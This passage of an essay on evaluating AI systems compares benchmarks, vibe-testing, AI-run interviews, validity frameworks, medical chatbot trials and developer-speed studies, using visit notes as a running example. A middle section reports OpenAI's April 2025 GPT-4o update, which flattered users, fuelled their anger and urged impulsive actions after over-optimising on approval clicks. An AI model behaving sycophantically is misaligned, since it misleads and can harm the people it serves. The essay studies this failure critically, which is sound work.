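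Qualitative researchers also found that drivers were crossing dangerous traffic to pull over for the identity check, and stopping repeatedly at night in dark parking lots. An accuracy test would count each of these checks as a success if the software recognised the driver. A survey could have uncovered the danger only if its designers had already thought to ask where drivers were when the request arrived. Now that the danger is known, Uber could count how often the app requests a check while a car is moving.

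Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues want developers to use findings like this when they choose a model's input variables, training data and loss function, but admit that they give no concrete directions for doing so. They also warn people who use qualitative findings in policy work not to generalise from them, but to make arguments about the population studied or explain how a system works in an everyday setting.

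### The interpretive position

Crabtree (2024), in *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research*, argues that how many people the researchers spoke to is the wrong thing to ask about a qualitative study. A leading HCI journal had rejected a study by him and his colleagues of how practitioners deal with the risks of AI, because it relied on two one-hour discussions with five people in total. He believes that HCI reviewers routinely ask for more participants, tables of demographic information, and scores for how often two people independently put the same passage in the same category.

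He calls such demands positivist. Positivism, as he uses the word, is the belief that the study of people should copy the natural sciences and look for causes in exact measurements. Interpretive researchers start from the observation that people act for reasons and already understand much of what they and others are doing. The researcher's job is to work out what an action means to those involved, which requires knowing their culture.

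Crabtree's main example concerns suicide statistics. In 1897 Émile Durkheim attributed differences between national suicide rates to social forces acting on individuals. In 1966 Jack Douglas objected that coroners, pathologists, relatives and others first have to decide together what a death meant, and that researchers must understand how they decide before analysing the figures. Likewise, a team that wants to count buried tasks in visit notes has to know what doctors regard as a task and when they would call it buried.

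On this view, sample size is irrelevant because interpretive researchers don't generalise from a sample of individuals to a population. They rely on members of a culture sharing its arrangements. Crabtree cites the sociologist Harvey Sacks's example of the linguist Benjamin Whorf, who produced a fairly decent grammar of a Native American language by talking to one speaker in New York. This is less surprising than it seems, because every speaker learned the language from a handful of people and can still talk to all the others. Agreement scores are also unsuitable, because an interpretive finding depends on the interaction between a particular researcher and particular participants, so there is no reason to expect somebody else to reproduce it.

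He proposes five other tests. Reviewers should ask whether the researchers explain how they dealt with the participants and reached their findings, and whether the material they present makes those findings self-evident. They should ask whether the study supplies or refines a "sensitising concept", which directs other researchers to something worth looking at without strictly defining it. They should also ask whether the insight could be useful beyond the people studied and whether it is relevant to HCI. One sensitising concept is "articulation work", the effort of fitting people's separate activities together. It came from research in a hospital and shaped the field of cooperative work with computers. Our doctor does articulation work when she goes through yesterday's notes to plan her morning.

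Researchers who want reproducible evidence have serious objections to small interview studies. An associate editor told Crabtree that HCI suffers from rather shallow interview studies without enough data. A reviewer he quotes accepted that many of a study's points were self-evidently important, but doubted that practitioners could rely on them after a limited set of interviews. A company that redesigns its notes after five interviews changes them for thousands of doctors whom nobody interviewed. Errors are also hard to discover in a study that nobody can repeat, which resembles John Pierce's old complaint about speech recognition.

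Self-evidence is also a weak safeguard, since a vivid quotation can make a mistaken account convincing. Crabtree tells reviewers not to think up ways to doubt the results or imagine how they could have been different, but anyone trained in controlled comparison would consider that most of a reviewer's job.

How many people a researcher needs to ask depends on the claim. One comment is enough to show that a complete note can still be of little use to a doctor. A few people who work at a clinic can probably describe how it hands over follow-up calls, because the arrangement is shared and Sacks's argument applies. Individual doctors may well differ on whether they want tasks at the top, so a claim that most of them do requires asking a good number of them, which cultural knowledge can't replace.

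Crabtree would probably not accept this division of labour. He finds surveys and statistics useful, but holds that qualitative and quantitative studies of people deal with different phenomena and are not accountable to each other. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommend mixing the two. Developers have little choice but to do so, because they have to decide what to measure. Douglas demands that researchers settle meanings before they count, which seems a reasonable order for developers to follow.

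### Vibe-testing

Many language model users with no training in HCI collect qualitative evidence by trying a new model on their own tasks and forming an impression, a practice known as vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people about the practice and then tried to turn it into a procedure that others could repeat.

In the survey, 82% of respondents had vibe-tested a model. They most often tried tasks from their own work (74%) or compared the output of different models (65%). When judging a response, 92% cared about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about fit with their workflow. 61% said benchmarks fail to measure fit with their workflow well, and 41% said the same of style, tone or personality. Most respondents (86%) had found a model significantly better or worse to use than they expected from its scores.

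That last figure is easy to overread because Itzhak and colleagues asked whether this had *ever* happened, so a person who had tried thirty models and been surprised by one would answer yes. The published percentages imply that 44 people answered the question and 38 said yes. When asked how closely their impressions matched published benchmark results, half of those who answered chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most respondents have been surprised by a model at some point, but many find benchmarks a fair guide most of the time. Before the first question, they had also read in an introduction that the research was about patterns "not captured by standard benchmarks".

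The sample matters even more than the wording. Itzhak and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through posts aimed at a technical audience on X, Reddit and similar sites. Of the respondents, 47% were AI or ML experts and another 47% had a technical background such as engineering; 92% used AI tools every day, and 88% used them for programming. People who enjoy comparing models are also the most likely to spend eight minutes on a survey about it. The 82% who vibe-test are therefore a share of this sample, not of AI users in general, and "fit for my workflow" mostly refers to the workflow of people who write code. Our doctor would be unlikely to respond, since her hospital probably chose the software, in which case she never had a second model to try.

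The survey also had open questions where people could give an example test prompt and explain what they look for in the response. Itzhak and colleagues withheld these answers to protect privacy, so their published results on this informal, qualitative practice are almost entirely percentages.

As a second source, they collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract each informal test, and checked the results by hand. From both sources, they defined vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both what they test and how they judge the answer. They list seven aspects of the test, including the type of task, its real-world setting and how much the prompt leaves unstated, and eleven aspects of the judgement, including clarity, fit with the user's workflow,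 and cognitive load, which is how tiring a response is to take in, partly because of its order. The doctor's complaint would fall under the last two.

They then automated the practice for programming problems. A language model converts a short description of a user into a profile, and another step rewrites each benchmark problem as that user might phrase it. Two models answer the rewritten problem. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers aspect by aspect from the user's point of view, and a set of weights combines their verdicts.

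The rewriting sometimes reversed the result. For a beginner student, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on only 3% of the original problems but on 77% of the rewritten ones. It won on 6% of neutral paraphrases, so different wording alone did not explain the change. For an advanced developer, GPT-5.1 won in both cases, with 91% of the original problems and 58% of the rewritten ones.

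These results are weaker evidence about real users than they may appear. Itzhak and colleagues wrote the four user descriptions themselves. Six graduate students checked a small number of the judges' decisions and agreed with 89% of them on the original problems, but the check on rewritten problems covered only eight comparisons and was inconclusive. The reversal therefore depends on judgements that people have not confirmed. The rewritten problems also contain new instructions, such as a request in one beginner version for a short explanation before each block of code. GPT-5.1 tends to be brief, so this request presumably made it more helpful. A user who writes her own prompts can add the same request, but the doctor can't because her notes arrive automatically.

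### Interviews conducted by AI

Interviewing, like vibe-testing, is done one person at a time, which is why interview studies are usually small. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to remove this limit by having Claude conduct the interviews. Anthropic (2025) tested the method on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from many occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Claude drafted an interview plan from the research goals, and the researchers edited it. Claude then interviewed each participant in writing for 10 to 15 minutes and asked follow-up questions based on their answers. Researchers analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool grouped and counted recurring themes.

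In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 86% of the general group reported that AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% of this group brought up the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and told nobody how the work got done. A manager who saw only the survey would think the tools were a success and might not realise that some employees were hiding their use of them. Whether people mention stigma depends partly on where the conversation goes, so the 69% is not the share who would say yes if asked about it.

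The company ran a much larger study in December 2025, when it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part during one week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries, conducted in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible and compares the study with the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide, though the number of interviews doesn't measure how much each person was able to say.

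The main advantage over an ordinary survey is that Claude could ask follow-up questions. It asked everyone the same initial questions, then adapted further ones to their answers. Many people began by talking about productivity but turned to life outside work when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible for them. For example, wanting to automate e-mails turned out to be about having more time with family. A rating of an e-mail tool would have recorded the preference, but not what the person wanted the tool for.

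But the researchers gave up close reading. One person spending five minutes on each transcript would need about 6,700 hours to read them all, which is more than three years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude assign each person's main wish to a single category and pull out representative quotations, and people then reviewed the quotations chosen for publication. The researchers therefore saw most of what the participants wrote as percentages. An interpretive researcher would object that nobody on the team had met the participants, and that how well the team understood them depends on a classifier.

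The large sample also did not remove selection bias. The 80,508 respondents were active Claude users who had already found AI worth using, and Claude asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. People who distrust AI companies are presumably less likely to accept an invitation from one. In later research on Americans in general, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

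The earlier study drew its participants from crowdwork platforms, and they knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have affected their answers. The study also showed a weakness of interviews in general, which is that people's descriptions of their behavior may not match what they do. In the interviews, 65% described their use of AI as mainly working together with the system and 35% as mainly handing tasks over. In logs of actual Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. Anthropic suggests that the two groups may differ, that people may rework the output after the chat has ended, or that they may see themselves as more involved than they are.

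Nearly 98% of the 1,250 participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, but this doesn't show that Claude interviews as well as a person does, because people can enjoy a conversation in which the interviewer misses the point. *Can AI interview?*, published in October 2026, reports that no earlier systematic study had directly compared the quality of the data from AI-led and human-led interviews. It describes an experiment that randomly assigned 41 participants to chat with either a human interviewer or a small model that researchers can run on their own machines. With so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

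Developers of such tools also have to decide how closely the interviewer should follow a script. *AInterviewer* (2026) presents an open-source system that keeps strictly to an interview guide, which makes the interviews easier to compare but leaves less room for unexpected answers. The paper reports positive pilot results but describes them as preliminary. Like Anthropic's interviewer in the 2025 study, the system works only in text, so it could ask every doctor who leaves a comment whether she found the task in time, but it couldn't see the sticky note on her monitor.

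## When the metrics and the users disagree

A clinic's visit notes might score 95% on a test of completeness while its doctors complain that they can't find what they need. The score and the complaints can both be right, and the clinic makes a mistake only if it treats the score as a measure of the notes' quality. Quality would then be the construct, which is the researchers' term for what a test is meant to measure, and the test would lack construct validity. Researchers can measure a note's length directly, but they have to infer its quality from things they can observe.

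A measure can fail badly on this count and still produce a precise score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Anyone who took that score as a measure of skill at booking flights would have concluded that the agent had considerable skill.

### From a concept to a score

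*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by an idea. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the idea to things researchers can observe. The instrument is the procedure for observing them, such as a classifier or instructions for human judges. The measurements are the scores the instrument produces.

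For the visit notes, the background concept might be usefulness. A doctor uses a note to plan her day, a colleague uses it to take over a patient, and an insurer uses it to check a bill, so each means something different by a useful note. The developers could choose usefulness for planning and define a note as usable if a doctor can list every task due that day from it within thirty seconds. This definition contains two variables, the tasks she lists and the time she takes, and a rule for combining them. The instrument would be twenty doctors, forty notes, written instructions and a stopwatch. The measurement might be that 62% of the notes are usable.

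Wallach and colleagues want to separate the definition of a concept from the instrument that measures it, partly so that more people can debate the definition. Few doctors could find the fault in a classifier's code, but any doctor could object that thirty seconds is too long when she has four minutes for all her notes. In their main example, text that demeans social groups, people with disabilities might point out that the definition omits the familiar pattern of calling them "inspirational".

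The framework then offers seven ways to question a measure. The examples for the visit notes are hypothetical.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example for the visit notes |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the procedure look reasonable? | A doctor notices that the instructions never explain what counts as a task. |
| Content | Does the definition include the important parts of the concept, and does the procedure follow it? | The definition omits tasks that the doctor must hand to a nurse. |
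| Convergent | Do the scores resemble those from a trusted measure of the same or a similar concept? | Notes with high scores also help a colleague take over a patient. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores don't simply rise as notes get shorter. |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores agree with what researchers already know about the concept? | Doctors complain less about notes with high scores. |
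| Predictive | Do the scores predict related events that the definition doesn't mention? | Clinics with high scores miss fewer follow-up calls. |
| Consequential | What happens because people measure this in this way? | Developers move tasks to the top and allergies drift to the bottom. |

According to Wallach and colleagues, ML researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only broadly, so the paid online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as one, and may have decided differently from one another. In mathematics, some benchmark scores fail on discriminant validity because they correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

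*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless. That goes further than the review supports, because an unvalidated benchmark may still be valid.

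User reports are open to the same questions. If a doctor says the software saves her ten minutes a day, that is good evidence that she is pleased with it, but someone still has to check whether her estimate of the time saved is reliable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions.

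OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

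The weights given to two rewards can determine which answer training favors. Suppose a user describes a rash plan to leave her job. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on a reward based on clicks, while an agreeable answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on clicks, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes answers like it more likely.

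In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. His account is informed guesswork, because OpenAI did not publish the details. He thinks people click thumbs-down in frustration, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

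Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their clicks, choices and usage patterns with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage it.

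Expert testers also talked to the model, a more organised form of vibe-testing. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

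OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It would also add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, invite volunteers to try a model before release. OpenAI does not explain in its account how strong testers' misgivings must be, or how many testers must share them, to stop a launch.

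The numbers that misled OpenAI came largely from users. A click is a form of user feedback, but it carries little information, because a person who is glad to hear that her bad plan is brilliant presses the same button as a person whose computer program now works. The clicks measured immediate approval, but OpenAI used them as part of its measure of how well the model served people. The A/B tests were a weak check on this mistake because they relied partly on the same clicks, so a model trained to earn approval would likely do well in them.

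The testers' evidence was weak in another way, because "slightly off" doesn't tell a developer what is wrong or how much it matters. Lambert remarks that odd models are common and that it is very hard to pin down what is odd about them. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If we treat their misgivings like the omission detector's flags, this case is one true positive, and the precision and recall are unknown. The case supports investigating such misgivings before a launch, for example by asking the testers which conversations felt wrong and reading them together, but it is much weaker support for letting any tester's unease stop a release.

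### Medical chatbots with and without patients

A model that does well on its own can also do badly when people use it for help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial led from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen these answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant.

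The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the conditions that led them to it. Each group supplied 600 responses.

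When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

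Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. The loss was therefore roughly 26 percentage points before the model made a useful suggestion, and at least another 34 between that suggestion and the participant's answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why. In 16 of them the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of these participants supplied more later. The models made mistakes too. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Across all conversations the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not much better at picking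 out the right ones. Two participants seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, for example because it "seemed pretty confident".

The usual tests without human participants did not predict any of this. The researchers tested the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants who used it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results showed no relationship with which scenarios real people found difficult.

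The trial has limits. Participants read about imaginary symptoms and had no reason to be frightened. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists, so part of the gap between the models and the participants may come from how many conditions each named. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people would do better with them. The comparison with the control group is the most reliable result because the trial randomly assigned who got a chatbot.

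The researchers could discover the failure by counting correct answers, without asking participants for their opinions, but they could explain it only by reading what participants had written. Even if the MedQA scores accurately measured medical knowledge, treating them as evidence about patients would be a mistake.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Software developers are better placed than a worried patient to judge whether a tool helps them, but they can still be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Each of the 16 experienced developers in the trial listed real tasks from a software project they knew well, having worked on it for an average of five years. They forecast how long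 each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

The measure was the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A change of −50% in completion time would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. The researchers also adjusted for task difficulty. Across 246 tasks averaging two hours, the developers forecast a change of −24%, and after the trial they believed it had been −20%. The measured change was +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%). At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 48. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting −39% and ML specialists −38%.

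Self-reports can still be useful. The researchers calculated the +19% itself from the time developers reported spending on each task. A developer can record that a task took ninety minutes, but to estimate how much AI helped, she has to guess how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers, other projects or later tools. An earlier trial at Google had suggested the opposite effect. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time needed by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The results could both be true, because the researchers set the task for the Google engineers, while METR's developers chose work in projects they already knew thoroughly.

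METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable, largely because of what the developers told it.

An increasing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran AI agents in the background often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard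 to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR concludes that AI likely speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that its estimate of the speedup is probably too low.

In the first trial, measurement showed that the developers' beliefs were wrong. In the second, the developers' comments revealed a fault in the data, which could not include completion times for the twenty-hour tasks that nobody submitted.

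Developers' estimates have meanwhile become more optimistic. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. The first trial measured a slowdown during the same months, though with different people and a different outcome. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains.

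### When the benchmark was the better guide

Benchmark scores sometimes predict users' results better than the users' preferences do. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programming assistants' scores on standard coding benchmarks with signs of what programmers preferred and with how much the programmers got done. The researchers randomly assigned 243 people to work without help or with one of seven language models, which either completed code as the person typed or answered questions in a chat window. Each person had 35 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. Software checked the solutions and recorded how long each one took.

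Programmers generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but a large difference in scores did not mean an equally large difference in speed. The researchers measured preference by how often programmers accepted suggested completions or copied code from the chat. These rates correlated with how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not with how well the programmers performed. A company that chose an assistant by counting accepted suggestions, which is easy to do, might pick one that programmers like but that does little for their work.

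This is decent evidence against relying on acceptance rates, but it somewhat overstates the benchmarks' value. Some of the 17 problems came from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, so the participants were partly doing the kind of exercise used to score the models. About 80% of them were students. Seven models is also a small sample for judging a correlation, and all of them are now old. The developers in METR's trial worked on large projects with strict standards, which is much less like a benchmark exercise.

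### Which errors each kind of evidence catches

Fixed tests are good at detecting when a model lacks an ability or an update has damaged one. They do not reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for, which is how OpenAI missed the sycophancy, or faults that appear only when an ordinary person has to supply the information.

Clicks, ratings and accepted suggestions catch failures that are obvious and annoying at the moment of use. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong. But these signals miss harm that feels pleasant or is slow to appear, and faults that the user can't see, such as an allergy the system left out.

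Qualitative user feedback is the best source for unexpected problems and for the reasons behind surprising metrics. It is poor evidence of how common a problem is, how large an effect is, or what would have happened without the system.

A controlled trial with real users can show whether people do better with a system than without it. One such trial found that the medical chatbots were no more help than a search engine, which no benchmark could have revealed. But researchers have to choose the outcome beforehand, and they can't make the comparison if people refuse to be in the group without the system.

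Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That fits the GPT-4o update but not METR's first trial, in which the researchers measured the right thing and the developers' impressions were mistaken. Asking what the claim is about is more useful than applying Bezos's rule. If doctors say that the software saves them ten minutes a day and a log shows two, the clinic should trust the log's figure. But if the log shows doctors spending less and less time on each note, and the doctors say this is because they have given up looking for anything in the notes, the clinic should believe them and stop counting the shorter times as an improvement.

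### Proposals to evaluate real use

Researchers still study model output far more often than its effect on people. Caban cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations included technical performance, 30% included anything centred on people, and 15% included both. Several proposals from 2026 would change this.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which good scores did not lead to good results. One is a hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj trace such failures to three habits: treating a convenient measure as if it were the real goal, testing only at the moment of use, and reporting averages that hide failures for particular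 groups. The cases show convincingly how evaluations go wrong, but a list of failures can't show how often a good benchmark score is followed by a good result.

They propose to measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do because she used the system:

utility = capability after use − capability before use

Capability here is a list of measurements for a particular person, goal and setting. "Before" can mean the person's ability before she ever used the system, or her ability without it at the same later date. Suppose a doctor used to make 90 of every 100 follow-up calls on time and needed 20 minutes each morning to plan her day. After six months with the visit-note software, she makes 96 on time and needs 12 minutes, a change of +6 calls and −8 minutes. But on a morning when the software is down, she makes only 84, six fewer than before she had it. A test done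 only while the software is running would miss that loss. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that people deciding whether to buy a system may need to combine the figures into one weighted score, but they would leave this to the last step.

To produce these figures, an organisation would first list everyone affected and what they are trying to achieve. It would then define the abilities that matter to each group, work out how the system might change them, and measure them over time. Most of this work is the step Wallach and colleagues find missing, going from a background concept to a definition, done separately for each group.

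Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting their tests of people and AI as a team with software. Participants would fix real bugs in public projects under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person working alongside AI, and a person who hands work to AI and reviews it later. Besides speed and quality, the researchers would record whether people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. They would also test whether people have become better or worse at working without help, which could detect the kind of loss the doctor suffered when her software was down.

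### The problem of scale

The main practical objection is that surveys and observation do not scale to large leaderboards. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that researchers could share the cost. They point to LMArena, a public website where volunteers compare chatbots, and to the companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. Both examples show that it is possible to recruit many people. But LMArena collects preferences, and this kind of evidence was misleading with GPT-4o and in the RealHumanEval experiment.

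Simulated users are cheaper, but the medical trial gives reason to distrust them. Caban reports a similar result from a test of shopping assistants with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, enough to reorder a leaderboard. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them understated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

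Another approach is to consult experts once and have a language model generate many test requests from their input. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with an organisation of social workers in American schools, who use chatbots to think through what they have seen in classrooms. The social workers helped fill in a template describing who uses the chatbot, what a good answer does, and what a realistic request contains. Six experts from the organisation thought aloud as they read samples of the requests generated from this template, and consistently found them more realistic than requests generated from a short description and a few examples.

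That gets more use out of expert knowledge, at least in one organisation. It improves the test questions, but somebody still has to find out whether the answers help a social worker or a child. For the visit notes, doctors could describe difficult consultations and a computer could produce a thousand examples overnight, but the clinic would still need some doctors to use the resulting notes at seven in the morning.

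Kulveit and colleagues think the hardest part is finding a signal that is easy to collect, such as a pattern in usage logs, and that matches the results of the slow methods. If a clinic discovered that doctors who scroll back up a note have usually lost a task, it could count scrolling in every note with almost no effort. They add that researchers need to know that such a signal measures what they claim it does before training a model on it. OpenAI had not established this for thumbs-up clicks.

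## Why a comment is hard to turn into a training signal

Suppose the developers of the visit-note software agree with the doctor and want to train the model on her comment, "It has everything, but the one thing I must do tomorrow is buried." A colleague could open the note, see the problem and fix it. But to turn the comment into a training signal for thousands of other notes, somebody has to decide what she means, which words in the note are at fault, how widely the complaint applies and what is worth giving up to satisfy it. They also have to work out whose complaints are missing and what the model will do once training rewards their interpretation.

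### What she means and which words are at fault

"Buried" could mean that the call comes too late in the note, that the paragraph around it is too long, or that nothing marks it as a task. Each problem needs a different fix. "It has everything" may be praise, or it may be half of the complaint, if the note contains so much that nothing stands out. In that case the model should write less. Metz and colleagues observe that people can interpret language feedback in different ways, and that current training methods often ignore its context, such as the person's background and the task. Someone who knew that this doctor reads her notes standing up, with four minutes to spare, would probably guess the right meaning, but it isn't clear from the comment alone.

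Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a model's choices deserve credit or blame for a result. Every token a language model writes is a choice, so even a short note contains hundreds. The comment mentions the telephone call, but the doctor most wants to read the words about the call, and making them less probable would teach the model to leave the call out. The mistake happened earlier, when the model opened with the patient's history and continued in the usual order, although no single word is wrong. A star rating spreads the blame over the whole note, and the comment narrows it down only if somebody can trace the problem from the buried call back to the opening sentence.

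### Other doctors, other notes and other aims

Putting tomorrow's task first would have been right for this note. If the patient had just had a severe reaction to a drug, the allergy should probably come first, and a visit that needs no follow-up has no task to move. Other doctors may also want a different order. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of cases in which people disagreed about which of two responses was better. Often they disagreed because the request had more than one valid reading or because they wanted a different length or organisation, not simply because they were careless. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. A complaint about the order of a note could be either, and one comment isn't enough to tell which.

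Developers can reduce this problem by recording the circumstances in which a comment applies, as *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes for preferences. The doctor's complaint would become something like "for planning the next day's work, prefer the note that opens with tasks". This protects the colleague who uses the note to take over a patient, but somebody still has to find out the circumstances. Shen and colleagues also point out that people's preferences shift as they use AI, so a doctor whose notes have opened with tasks for six months may start to complain about something else.

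Even if every doctor agreed about the order, developers would have to decide how much it matters compared with accuracy or completeness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of human judgements that the chip company NVIDIA published for training reward models, ranked such priorities in its annotation rules. Overall helpfulness came first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, so a clear note that omitted a required detail would tend to lose to a complete note with a buried task. That ranking is sensible for a general chatbot, but a hospital might want a different one. The ranking is at least visible in the guidelines, whereas developers who combine several ratings into one reward often obscure the trade-off, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*.

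Some of the people a system affects also never comment on it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises school students on applying to college. The company asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gain slightly, and the students who needed the grant may never hear of it. In the visit notes example, the doctors who have given up reading the notes have no reason to fill in the form, and the patient waiting for the call never sees the form.

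### When the comment becomes a target

Even if the developers settle all this and give a note one point when its first two lines contain a task for the next day, they may run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

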